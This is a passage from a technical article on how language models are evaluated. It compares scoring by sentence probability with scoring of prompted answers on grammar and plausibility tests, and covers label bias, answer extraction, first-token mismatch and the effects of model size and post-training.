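| whirlpool bath | 0.004 | 0.00001 | 400 |
| puddle | 0.006 | 0.0001 | 60 |
| cup | 0.003 | 0.0006 | 5 |
| coffee cup | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 5 |

Without the correction, *puddle* wins by 0.002. The four options have a combined probability of only 0.0135, and the 0.9865 left for everything else is far larger than that 0.002 gap. With the correction, *whirlpool bath* wins easily because adding the question makes it 400 times as probable.

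The division completely removes the effect of wording if each wording takes a fixed share of its concept's probability. Suppose *whirlpool bath* accounts for 1% of all mentions of baths, with or without the question. That 1% appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so the result measures how much the question raised the concept's probability. But the division also removes the concept's general likelihood, which is sometimes useful evidence.

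The results for the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, show both effects. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Test | Total | Mean per token | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| COPA | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

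Across eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, the correction was best or tied for best on between 62.5% and 87% of the test sets. It lost ten points on ARC Easy, where Holtzman and colleagues found that many right answers are stock phrases, so an answer's general likelihood helps to identify it. In HellaSwag, GPT-2 wrote the wrong continuations, and many of them are strange even out of context. Their low baseline probability is a good clue that they are wrong, and dividing by it removes that clue. On OpenBookQA, the choice of formula changed the same model's accuracy by almost 25 points.

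Holtzman and colleagues attribute most of the gain to reduced competition, and tested this by reversing the COPA items. They scored "the bar closed" after "It was 3 AM so", instead of "it was 3 AM" after "The bar closed because". In the original order, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the answer's log-probability from about −16 to −20, making it roughly 55 times less probable. In the reversed order, the same change left the score at about −12. Wording therefore affects the score, but its effect on accuracy is less clear. After the reversal, accuracy with uncorrected scores rose for four of the eight models, fell for three and stayed the same for one. For the largest model it fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, while the correction raised it to 89.2% in the original order. Reversed sentences can be less natural, which may hide some of the benefit of reducing competition, but competition alone doesn't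 explain the whole gain.

### Why base models are still tested this way

Lambert explains that evaluators mostly score base models by log-probability because these models may not answer questions at all. Cloze scoring avoids this problem by supplying the candidate answers. It is still widely used, and Katz (2026) notes in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* that lm-evaluation-harness implements it as a standard method across hundreds of benchmarks.

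The log-probability margin also shows progress that graded answers would miss. Suppose that, during training, the right answer's margin over its closest rival rises from −3 to −0.5. The model still picks the wrong answer, but the right answer's probability has risen from about 5% of the rival's to about 60%. Developers can track this change across saved versions of the model, long before the model can hold a conversation.

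Minimal pairs give more detail than perplexity about what a model is learning. Warstadt and colleagues retrained an older type of network on samples of Wikipedia ranging from 125,000 to 64 million tokens. Perplexity on held-out text fell from 595 to 53 as the samples grew, but grammatical knowledge improved unevenly. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points on matching *themselves* or *herself* to its noun, but by less than half a point on the rules that exclude questions such as "Which is John fixing bikes?"

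## Asking the model and grading its answer

Instead of comparing the probabilities of two sentences, a tester can ask the model about them. For the cabinet sentences, the question usually takes one of five forms:

| Format | Question | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Is the following sentence a good sentence of English? The keys to the cabinet is on the table. Respond with either Yes or No as your answer. | No |
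| Choice | Which sentence is a better English sentence? 1) The keys to the cabinet are on the table. 2) The keys to the cabinet is on the table. Respond with either 1 or 2 as your answer. | 1 |
| Rating | How acceptable is this sentence, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely)? | A higher number for the version with *are* |
| Free answer | Is there a mistake in this sentence? If so, correct it. | A grammatical correction |
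| Reasoning first | The choice question, plus a request to find the subject of each sentence before answering | 1, at the end of the reasoning |

The yes/no and choice wordings come from Hu and Levy, and the others are invented.

A yes/no question presents one sentence at a time, so the answer depends on the model's threshold for accepting a sentence. Choosing between two sentences doesn't require a threshold. In Hu and Levy's experiments, every model that beat chance did better on choices than on yes/no questions about the same sentences.

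Ratings can show small differences in acceptability, but only if the model varies its ratings. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to forecast how many of 100 readers would answer a comprehension question correctly, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the options. Qwen3-14B answered 70 for 232 of the 240 passages, so its forecasts gave almost no information about which questions were hard.

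A free answer offers no options to guess from, but it is harder to grade. A model could correct the cabinet sentence to "The key to the cabinet is on the table", which is grammatical, but a grader that looked only for *are* would mark it wrong.

### From question to mark

Hu and Levy tried three wordings of each question: a plain one, one that began by telling the model it was a helpful writing assistant, and a longer one that put the sentences before the question. Testers may also include solved examples in the prompt, usually three to eight. Lambert warns that changing only the formatting can lower a model's score from 60% to nearly zero.

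At a temperature of zero, the model writes its most probable token. If that token is an answer label such as "1", the written answer is also the most probable label. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with fables, therefore compares the written answer with the most probable label only at higher temperatures. It found that GPT-4o's answer labels were consistently among its 20 most probable tokens.

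Reasoning models usually do best at a temperature above zero, so their answers are partly random. Some testers take several answers and score the most common one. If a model chooses the right one of two sentences 70% of the time, the majority of five independent answers will be right about 84% of the time, but if it is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 32% of the time. Majority voting therefore exaggerates the model's existing preference, and its scores are not comparable with scores from single answers. Lambert also reports that repeated evaluations of a reasoning model with the same settings typically have a standard deviation of 0.25 to 1.5 points.

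After the model replies, a program has to extract its answer from the text. Searching for "1" would miss "The first sentence is better" and could misread "Sentence 1 is wrong". In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) labelled 2,070 replies to survey questions by hand and tested several extraction methods on a held-out part of them. String matching identified the answer correctly in 55% of cases. A language model trained on 80 of the labelled replies reached 96%, and one trained on 1,000 reached 99%. A benchmark that used string matching on these replies would have mostly measured how the models phrased them. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) also traces inconsistent multiple-choice results to how testers extract answers.

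Many evaluations count a reply in the wrong format as a wrong answer. To prevent formatting errors, one prompt that Lambert reproduces tells the model twice to finish with the exact phrase "Therefore, the answer is", followed by a letter in parentheses. This makes the answer easier to extract, but a correct answer in another format is still marked wrong.

If the answer is a label, it can be checked against a key, but a free-form answer needs a rule, a person or another language model to judge it. The grader also has to decide how to score refusals. Llama 2 7B Chat refused every question in the "moral scenarios" part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, so it failed that part when Wang and colleagues graded its text.

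### What is scored and how it is read

Sentence probabilities and written answers differ in two ways. A test can score the sentence itself or an answer about it, and the tester can read the result from probabilities or from text the model generates, so there are four combinations.

To score the sentence itself from generated text, a researcher would let the model continue "The keys to the cabinet" and check which verb it writes. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025) analyses a test of this kind that uses pronouns to measure whether models misgender people. One version compares the probabilities of different pronouns in a blank, and the other lets the model write and checks which pronoun it uses. The two versions can give different results even when they use the same probability distribution, and how often this happens depends on how dominant the most probable token is.

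For example, with the invented probabilities from earlier, 0.20 for *are* and 0.05 for *is*, a probability comparison always favours *are*. With sampling, one in five of the continuations that start with one of these verbs will start with *is*. Three quarters of all continuations will start with something else and may never test the contrast.

Two more studies evaluate models by their answers. Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked models what a sentence implies and compared the probabilities of the possible replies. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked models whether sentences were grammatical and graded the replies.

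| | Read from probabilities | Read from generated text |
|---|---|---|
| **The sentence itself** | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences (Hu and Levy, direct method) | Let the model continue the sentence and check its choice of word (*Agree to Disagree?*, for pronouns) |
| **An answer about the sentence** | Compare the probabilities of "1" and "2", or "Yes" and "No" (Hu and Levy, prompts; Cho) | Have the model write its answer and grade it (Dentella and colleagues) |

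Much of the research on "prompting" compares label probabilities and generates no text, so, like sentence scoring, it needs access to probabilities. Hu and Levy left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 for this reason. In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Holtzman and Tan define prompting as interacting with a model in natural language and observing its output text, its probability distributions or both, so readers can't tell from the word alone which kind of test a paper ran.

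Comparing sentence probabilities with label probabilities shows the effect of asking a question, and comparing label probabilities with written answers shows the effect of generating text. A study that compares sentence probabilities directly with written answers changes both at once, so a difference in scores could come from either.

### Preferences for positions, labels and "yes"

A model may favour the option listed first (position bias) or a particular symbol such as "A" or "1" (label bias), whatever the options are. Guo and colleagues cite an experiment by Robinson and colleagues in which GPT-3 gave its highest probability to "A" under both orders of the same list. A tester who swaps the options but leaves the labels in place can detect either bias but can't tell which one it is, because "A" is also the first position. To distinguish them, the tester would have to change the labels as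 well.

Hu and Levy asked each choice question in both orders and averaged the results. Suppose a model's log-probability margin in favour of the grammatical sentence is 0.5, but it also has a fixed preference of 1.2 for the label "1". The total margin is 1.7 when the grammatical sentence is option 1, so the model answers correctly, and −0.7 when it is option 2, so the model answers incorrectly. Its accuracy over the two orders is 50%, the same as guessing, but averaging the two margins cancels the bias and recovers the 0.5. A tester with only the written answers would see "1" both times and could not tell whether the model favoured either sentence.

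Cho asked Qwen2 models choice questions about inferences such as the one from "The movie is good" to "The movie is not excellent". People draw this kind of inference much more readily for some word pairs than for others, but in several conditions the models chose the expected reading almost uniformly across all 60 pairs. A preference for answering "1" would produce the same result, because the expected reading is always option 1 in the prompts Cho lists, and Cho does not report swapping the options.

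Examples in the prompt can bias a model towards particular answer labels. One of Wang and colleagues' prompts included a dummy question with the answer "C". The first-token probabilities of Llama 2 70B Chat then favoured "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when a prompt told the model to start with a single letter. Changing the dummy answer to "A/B/C" moved the choices towards "A" and "B".

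*Choices Speak Louder than Questions* reports that the content of the options can influence a model's decision more than the question does. It proposes a score based on how much the question changes each option's probability. This score resembles Holtzman and colleagues' correction for surface-form competition, described earlier.

Yes/no questions have a bias of their own. Dentella and colleagues found that the three models they tested tended to say yes. In Leivada's summary of the study, the question was whether a sentence was grammatically correct, and the models answered "yes" most of the time, regardless of the sentence. On a test where 90% of the sentences were grammatical, a model that always said yes would score 90%. Hu and Levy therefore used balanced accuracy:

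balanced accuracy = (share of good sentences accepted + share of bad sentences rejected) / 2

A model that always answers "Yes" has a balanced accuracy of 50%, because it accepts every good sentence and rejects none of the bad ones. But balanced accuracy can miss a biased model's ability to tell good sentences from bad ones. Suppose the probability of "Yes" is 0.95 for the good sentence, with *are*, and 0.80 for the bad one, with *is*. The model accepts both and gets one of the two questions wrong, even though "Yes" is more probable for the good sentence. Cho's yes/no test compares these two probabilities, so this model would pass.

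The question format can affect whether a model appears to know something. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) took multiple-choice questions that models answered correctly regardless of the order of the options, and turned each option into a true-or-false question. As its title suggests, a model may pick the right option because the others look worse, yet still accept some of those others as true when asked about them separately.

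### When the first token and the text disagree

The way to run a multiple-choice test that takes the least compute is to compare the probabilities of the answer labels as the first token of the reply. This works if the model would start its reply with a label, but a post-trained model may instead start with "Sure", begin an explanation or refuse.

Wang and colleagues measured how often the label with the highest first-token probability differed from the answer in the model's text. They tested six post-trained models on 414 survey questions about public issues, with the options in ten different orders. For Llama 2 chat models, the mismatch rate fell from 66.2% at 7 billion parameters to 13.3% at 70 billion. Refusals caused part of the mismatch but not all of it. On MMLU, four of the six models gave these results:

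| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy from text | Accuracy from first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

The two accuracies for Mistral 7B differ by less than one percentage point, even though the two methods chose different answers on 15% of the questions.

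Later work has found the same problem in newer models. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways in which first-token scoring fails. The most probable token may not be a label, or it may look like a label but mean something else, like the "A" in "A possible answer could be C". On MMLU, the most probable first token of Llama 3.1 8B was a valid label for only 9.5% of questions.

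One remedy is prefilling, which means writing the beginning of the model's reply for it. After "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", the most probable token was a valid label 99.3% of the time. For Phi-4, prefilling raised the share only from 10.7% to 41.2%. Prefilling can also make answers worse. On one test of moral decisions, it lowered Gemma 7B's accuracy from 77.5% to 64.3%.

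Guo and colleagues found a more extreme failure in their forecasting test. Their prompt quoted the comprehension question, including the question's instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked for the forecast. For 118 of the 120 prompts in one set, Qwen3-4B's most probable next token was one of those letters, so the model was about to answer the comprehension question instead of giving a forecast. The scoring software still produced a normal-looking forecast because it used only the tiny probabilities of the five permitted numbers and rescaled them to sum to 1.

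Averaged over three Qwen3 models, these forecasts scored 0.49 at ranking the questions the reader got right above those it got wrong, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Prefilling the start of the forecast raised the score to 0.62, but the forecasts' squared error was still slightly larger than that of a constant guess of 50%.

A simple check is to add up the probabilities of all the permitted labels. If "1" has a probability of 0.0003, "2" has 0.0001 and "The" has 0.9, then "1" is three times as probable as "2", but the model may be about to write "The second sentence is better". Guo and colleagues also advise letting the model continue freely to see how it answers, and checking that the labels start with different tokens. Even a missing space can spoil the comparison. With one Mistral model, the most probable next token was often just the space that the chat template had left out.

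The ranking of the four answer letters can still be informative when their total probability is low. When Cappelletti and colleagues compared only those letters, without prefilling, Llama 3.1 8B still chose the right one on 63.1% of MMLU questions, even though it was rarely about to write a letter.

Some post-trained models seem to strongly favour one opening token even though others would work about as well. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that on school mathematics problems, Gemma4-31B-it gave its most probable opening token an average probability of 0.995. Forcing it to start with any of the next 19 most probable tokens made little difference to whether it solved the problem. The base version of the model had a much flatter distribution, but its success rate fell from 70% with the most probable opening token to 55% with the twentieth.

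For a model that reasons before answering, the first token is the start of the reasoning. The probability of the final answer "1" depends on every possible chain of reasoning r:

P(1 | question) = Σ P(r | question) × P(1 | question, r)

A model can reach the same answer through far too many chains of reasoning to add up their probabilities, so even a tester with full access to the model has to estimate the answer's probability by sampling. *Look at the Text* (2024), from largely the same team as *My Answer is C*, recommends grading the written answer because it was more robust than the first-token choice when the prompt changed. The exception was a Mistral model whose first tokens agreed with its written answers, for which the two methods were about equally robust.

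### Skills the question adds

To answer the choice question about the cabinet, a model must not only prefer *are* but also interpret "better", compare two sentences in its context, and connect the result to the right number. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, call such extra requirements auxiliary task demands, an idea from developmental psychology. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when somebody names it, well before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand.

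Hu and Frank expected these demands to lower weaker models' scores more. They tested 13 open-weight base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. For grammar and word prediction, they compared direct probabilities with the probabilities of answers to a question. For two kinds of reasoning problem, they compared the probabilities of given answers with answers that the model wrote itself. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting but wrong price for the coat is $3, and the correct price is $1.50. A model passes the easier version if it gives the correct answer a higher probability than the tempting one, but in the harder version it has to write the correct answer itself.

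The less demanding method generally gave better results, but its advantage tended to shrink as models grew. This trend was statistically significant for number patterns, word prediction and grammar, though only narrowly for grammar (p = 0.046). It was not significant for problems like the one about the coat, where larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer. The Pythia models, which had much less training data than the others, mostly did not follow the trend. On the grammar questions, neither the Pythia nor the OLMo models did noticeably better than chance at any size tested.

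Training had a similar effect. Hu and Frank tested ten saved versions of OLMo 7B and found that the less demanding methods revealed its abilities earlier in training. A small or partly trained model can therefore score low on a prompted test either because it lacks the ability being tested or because it can't handle the added demands of the prompt, and the score alone doesn't show which. Because the experiments used base models and only one wording per question, they don't show how large the gap between methods is for today's post-trained models.

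### What only a question can test

Some properties are difficult to isolate by comparing probabilities, because a sentence's probability reflects its grammar, meaning, style and word choice together. A question can separate them, as in Hu and Levy's example of asking which of two sentences is more plausible but less well formed. For the cabinet sentence, a tester could ask which noun is the subject, or why *is* is wrong, to learn whether the model can state the rule in addition to following it.

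Asking a question also lets the model work towards its answer in steps. Once it has written that the subject is *keys*, it can use that text in everything it writes next. Scoring a fixed sentence doesn't allow this, because the model writes nothing. Holtzman and Tan point out that researchers discovered the benefits of step-by-step reasoning through prompting, before developers began to train models for it. They argue that prompting is a form of behavioural science, and that many people's careless use of it is no reason to avoid using it rigorously.

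Written answers are also closer to what users see, although users rarely ask chatbots multiple-choice questions. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber argue for tests in which models construct and explain their answers, because multiple choice matches real use poorly and cannot fully test knowledge. With commercial models, the answer may also depend on a system prompt and other software around the model. Lambert notes that outsiders don't know how these affect the results, so a graded answer measures the whole product, not just the model.

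## Experiments that score the same sentences both ways

Researchers compare the two methods by running both on the same model with the same sentences. They can then measure how accurate each method is and how often the two agree on individual sentence pairs. Two methods that are each right on 80% of pairs can still disagree, because they may fail on different pairs.

### The early comparisons

In 2023, Hu and Levy tested six models: three sizes of Google's Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. They used four tasks, listed here from the most to the least similar to ordinary next-word prediction:

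| Task | Materials | Direct score |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word | 384 factual sentences and 222 openings of news articles | Log-probability of the real last word |
| Choose between two last words | 395 pairs such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview" | Which word is more probable |
| Judge one sentence | 735 grammatical minimal pairs | Which sentence is more probable |
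| Choose between two sentences | The same 735 pairs | Which sentence is more probable |

For each task they compared the direct score with the results of three prompts. The direct score was nearly always the best or close to it. Among the exceptions, the smallest Flan-T5 predicted last words best when the prompt began by calling it a helpful writing assistant. Another exception was that two of the OpenAI models did relatively well at choosing between two words when the prompt put the sentence before the question.

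Hu and Levy also correlated the direct and prompted scores across items. The correlation generally weakened further down the list of tasks. It also weakened when the prompt had more text between the sentence and the model's answer.

The third task puts prompting at a disadvantage, because a yes/no answer depends on a threshold and the direct score does not. The fourth task needs no threshold, and prompting came closer to the direct score there. Hu and Levy tested no chat models and put no solved examples in their prompts, so their results are a poor guide to current systems.

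Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, moved the comparison from grammar to common sense. They tested the base and post-trained versions of three models with 7 billion parameters each: Mistral, Falcon and MPT. The hardest pairs described two people in reversed roles, such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". Both events are possible, but the first is more likely. Mistral's accuracy on these pairs depended heavily on the method:

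| Method | Base | Post-trained | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence log-probability | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Choice between the two sentences | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Prompt that first defines plausibility | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Yes or no for each sentence | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.25 |

The post-trained model scored 11 points higher with the choice prompt than with log-probabilities. With each of the other three prompts it scored lower than with log-probabilities, so testing only one of those would have led to the opposite conclusion. Falcon and MPT stayed at chance with every prompt, including the choice prompt, although they assigned the likelier event a higher log-probability in 71% to 79% of the same pairs. People rated the likelier event higher in 95% of them.

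On easier pairs, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", log-probabilities were right 93% to 97% of the time in all six models. Their main advantage in this study is therefore consistency. A tester can apply the same formula to any model without first searching for a prompt that works.

Log-probability can be compared for a whole sentence or for one key word, and the choice affects the result. In a second experiment, Kauf and colleagues put each target sentence after either a related sentence or an unrelated one. For example, "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail" followed a sentence about a girl dressed as a canary. The related sentence made the key word, here *beak*, more probable in 90% to 99% of items, depending on the model, but made the whole target sentence more probable in only 76% to 84%. Once a model has processed *beak*, the words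 about the yellow tail are easy to predict in either context, and the later words can outweigh the difference at the key word.

Small models don't always score higher by sentence probability than by prompting. Cho tested models of up to 7 billion parameters on implied meanings and found that probability scores were mostly lower than prompted ones, and that the two correlated weakly. But the probability method compared "The movie is not excellent" with "The movie is excellent" after "The movie is good". The expected reading, "not excellent", has an extra word, which lowers its total probability, and Cho describes no correction for length. The choice prompts also listed their options in a fixed order. For both reasons, the result is weak evidence that prompting reveals more than probability does.

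### Agreement on individual pairs

Song and colleagues ran the most thorough test of agreement. Their 21 models had from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and their 1,048 sentence pairs came from BLiMP and from examples in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. They used eight prompts, some asking for a choice between two sentences and some for a judgment of one. All the models beat chance with both methods, but the agreement between the methods, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only about 0.25. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two accurate methods would show by chance:

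κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each method were right on 85% of the pairs and their errors were unrelated, both would be right on about 72% and both wrong on about 2%, so they would agree on 74.5%. At the same accuracy, a kappa of 0.25 would raise agreement to about 81%. With a kappa that low, the pairs a model fails when prompted are a poor guide to the pairs it fails by probability.

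Song and colleagues then asked whether a model's answers depend on its own sentence probabilities. Some agreement would arise even if they didn't, because both methods tend to find the right answer. The researchers therefore correlated model A's prompted margins (how strongly its answers favour one sentence in each pair) with model B's probability margins. If A has special access to its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match B's, even when B is almost identical to A.

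The near-identical models came from the OLMo 2 family, which includes versions that differ only in the random numbers used to start training. Song and colleagues measured similarity both by how closely two models were related and by how well their probability margins correlated. They ran the analysis on the 294 pairs where the models and methods disagreed enough for any special access to be detectable.

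In the grammar experiment, a model's answers predicted its own probabilities about as well as they predicted those of its near-twins, its base or post-trained counterpart, or other models in its family. The correlation was lower only for unrelated models, by 0.03. After an adjustment for how similar the models' probabilities were, self-prediction was slightly worse than expected. A second experiment, on next-word prediction, gave the same result, even with nonsense sentences and random strings of words, where the models had no right answer to agree on. However, none of the correlations in the grammar experiment exceeded 0.25, so a small advantage for self-prediction could have been hard to detect.

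Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, had reported that models do have such access. They trained models on 30,000 examples to predict properties of their own output, such as its second character, without writing the output first. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first model's output. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, reached 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama, trained on GPT-4o's behaviour, reached 36.6%. Extra training data did not close the gap.

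The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Before the special training, Binder and colleagues' models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Even afterwards, they failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review. Song and colleagues used no special training and tested a different quantity, the probability of a given sentence. They also object that Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so each might learn to predict its own behaviour more easily than the other's without any introspection. Neither study gives a tester reason to treat an ordinary prompted answer as a report of the model's sentence probabilities.

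### The effect of model size

In Song and colleagues' experiment, models with fewer than 70 billion parameters were more accurate when scored by sentence probability than when prompted, and the reverse was true of models with 70 billion or more. Two studies from 2026 show how this reversal happens, and that it does not always happen at 70 billion.

Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested six families of open-weight models on 121,305 MultiBLiMP pairs in 101 languages, giving every language equal weight. Their prompt asked which of two sentences was grammatically correct in the named language and told the model to respond only with 1 or 2. For the largest base model in each family, accuracy averaged 81.85% by sentence probability and 70.06% by prompt. Google's Gemma 4 family shows the effect of size most clearly:

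| Gemma 4 model | Base, direct | Base, prompted | Post-trained, direct | Post-trained, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B (2.3 billion) | 80.86 | 50.15 | 72.28 | 63.06 |
| E4B (4.5 billion) | 82.63 | 64.78 | 74.61 | 63.03 |
| 26B | 83.96 | 76.06 | 74.56 | 77.75 |
| 31B | 85.56 | 84.38 | 76.09 | 82.33 |

The direct score rises by less than 5 points from the smallest base model to the largest, while the prompted score rises by 34 points. The smallest model answers at chance, although it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability about four times out of five. Larger models mostly gain the ability to answer the question, as one would predict from Hu and Frank's work on auxiliary task demands.

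The gap closes at different model sizes in different families. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 80.88% by probability and 54.51% by prompt, a gap of 26 points. The base version of Qwen 3.5 9B scored 79.44% by probability and 78.24% by prompt.

White and Arase made a similar comparison on their English pairs. For the prompted score, they asked whether each sentence was acceptable and checked which sentence gave "Yes" the higher probability. This avoids the threshold problem in Hu and Levy's third task. These are percentages of correct rankings:

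| Model | Sentence probability | Yes/no prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, base | 77.3 | 52.9 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 78.1 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 77.9 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 74.9 | 79.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B, base | 77.4 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 75.3 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, base | 76.6 | 85.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B, post-trained | 58.9 | 88.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, post-trained | 76.4 | 85.1 |
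| Qwen2.5 72B, post-trained | 75.2 | 87.2 |

The base models' sentence-probability scores again vary little with size, staying within about three points of one another, while their prompted scores range from 52.9% to 85.9%. But here five of the seven base models scored higher with the prompt, including two with only 7 or 8 billion parameters. A base model can therefore score higher when asked a question if the tester reads the answer from probabilities and compares the two sentences.

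The comparison also depends on which grammatical phenomena are tested. MultiBLiMP tests only agreement, which large models handle almost perfectly in well-documented languages. The base version of Gemma 4 31B scored 98.4% on its English pairs by probability, so prompting could hardly do better. White and Arase's pairs cover all of BLiMP's phenomena, and which method scores higher depends on the phenomenon, a difference that overall scores hide. With common words, six base models averaged 66.6% by sentence probability and 87.0% by prompt on whether a verb can go without its object. On one type of question with a distant subject, they averaged 95.7% by probability and 75.5% by prompt.

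### What post-training changes

In Chen and Jumelet's experiment, the base version of Gemma 4 31B scored slightly higher by probability (85.56%) than by prompt (84.38%), while the post-trained version scored higher by prompt (82.33%) than by probability (76.09%). Both scores fell after post-training, and the order reversed because the probability score fell by more than 9 points and the prompted score by only about 2. The reversal therefore doesn't show that post-training taught the model to express its knowledge of grammar.

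The direct score fell after post-training in the largest model in each of the six families, though usually by much less. Qwen 3.5 35B lost only 1 point. Average prompted accuracy hardly changed, from 70.06% to 69.60%. A few smaller Qwen models scored higher by probability after post-training.

Chen and Jumelet compared the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 4 31B pair by pair. Both versions were right on 78.2% of the pairs, and both were wrong on 4.5%. The post-trained version got 14.5% wrong that the base version had got right, and corrected only 2.9%. The base version's preference had been fairly weak on most of the pairs that the post-trained version newly got wrong. Its median log-probability margin was 5.0 on those pairs and 8.0 on the pairs that both versions got right.

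Some of the lost pairs look easy. After post-training, the model gave "Many details remains to be worked out" a higher probability than the version with *remain*. Of the 43 English pairs it lost, 37 had no attractor between the subject and the verb. Losses were more common in languages with little text on the web (25.4% of pairs) than in the seven best-documented languages (8.0%). The difference remained when Chen and Jumelet compared pairs with equal margins in the base model.

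Chen and Jumelet scored base models on plain text and post-trained models on the same sentences inside their chat templates. The comparison shows how each version performs in its usual format, but not how much of these losses comes from the new weights and how much from the template. A cleaner test would score both versions in both formats.

White and Arase's results suggest that the template does not fully explain the drop. They describe their score as the probability of a bare sentence. On that measure, Gemma 4 31B fell from 77.4% to 58.9% after post-training, a bigger drop than in Chen and Jumelet's experiment. Putting "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable." before each candidate raised the post-trained score to 66.2%, so some of the loss depends on the surrounding text. They suggest that the probability of a bare sentence may partly reflect what the model learned about dialogue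 format.

Other models changed far less on the same test. Qwen2.5 72B lost 1.4 points, and Llama 3.1 70B gained 1.1. In Kauf and colleagues' experiments, post-training mostly changed the log-probability scores by only a few points, and the largest change was Mistral's 9-point drop on the reversed roles. The damage to sentence probabilities therefore depends on the model, and the developers have not published enough about their training to explain why Gemma 4's scores fell so much more than the others'.

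### Answers that depend on the order

Chen and Jumelet put the correct sentence first in about half of their prompts, but asked about each pair only once. A model that always answered "1" would score about 50%, the same as a model that guessed. A tester has to ask about each pair in both orders to tell the two apart.

Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026), in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, tested 19 models of 1 billion to 12 billion parameters on 1,444 pairs of Ukrainian sentences. They labelled the sentences in each pair A and B, compared the model's probabilities for the two letters, then swapped the sentences and repeated the comparison. Order consistency is the share of pairs for which the model picks the same sentence both times. A model that picks letters at random scores about 0.5, and one that always picks the same letter scores 0.

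The average was 0.242, and ten of the 19 models scored below 0.05. The table shows some of the results, with accuracy calculated over all the pairs. MamayLM and the two Lapa models are Gemma 3 models that other developers trained further on Ukrainian.

| Model | Accuracy by probability | Accuracy by prompt | Order consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, base | 0.684 | 0.528 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B, base | 0.801 | 0.846 | 0.19 |
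| Lapa 12B, base | 0.889 | 0.758 | 0.00 |
| Lapa 12B, post-trained | 0.886 | 0.986 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 0.736 | 0.738 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 3 4B, post-trained | 0.766 | 0.731 | 0.67 |
| MamayLM 4B, post-trained | 0.868 | 0.867 | 0.76 |

No base model reached 0.2, whatever its size. All four models that scored above 0.6 were post-trained, but the post-trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B scored only 0.04 and 0.00.

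Babarytskyi and colleagues conclude that an inconsistent model's prompted accuracy reflects its preference for a position and carries no information about grammar. That is right for a test that asks once and records the letter, but too strong for the accuracies in the table, which come from averaging the two margins. As in Hu and Levy's method, averaging cancels a constant preference for one letter, so a model whose answers depended only on position would score about 0.5. Gemma 3 12B scored 0.846, so its answers must contain information about the sentences, even though its preference for a letter usually outweighs that information. A tester needs the probabilities to recover most of it.

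Babarytskyi and colleagues used McNemar's test to check whether the two methods differed in accuracy for the four models with consistency above 0.6. The test compares the methods only on pairs that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Three of the models showed no significant difference. The fourth, Gemma 3 4B, did better by probability, with 10.4% of pairs right only by probability and 6.9% right only by prompt.

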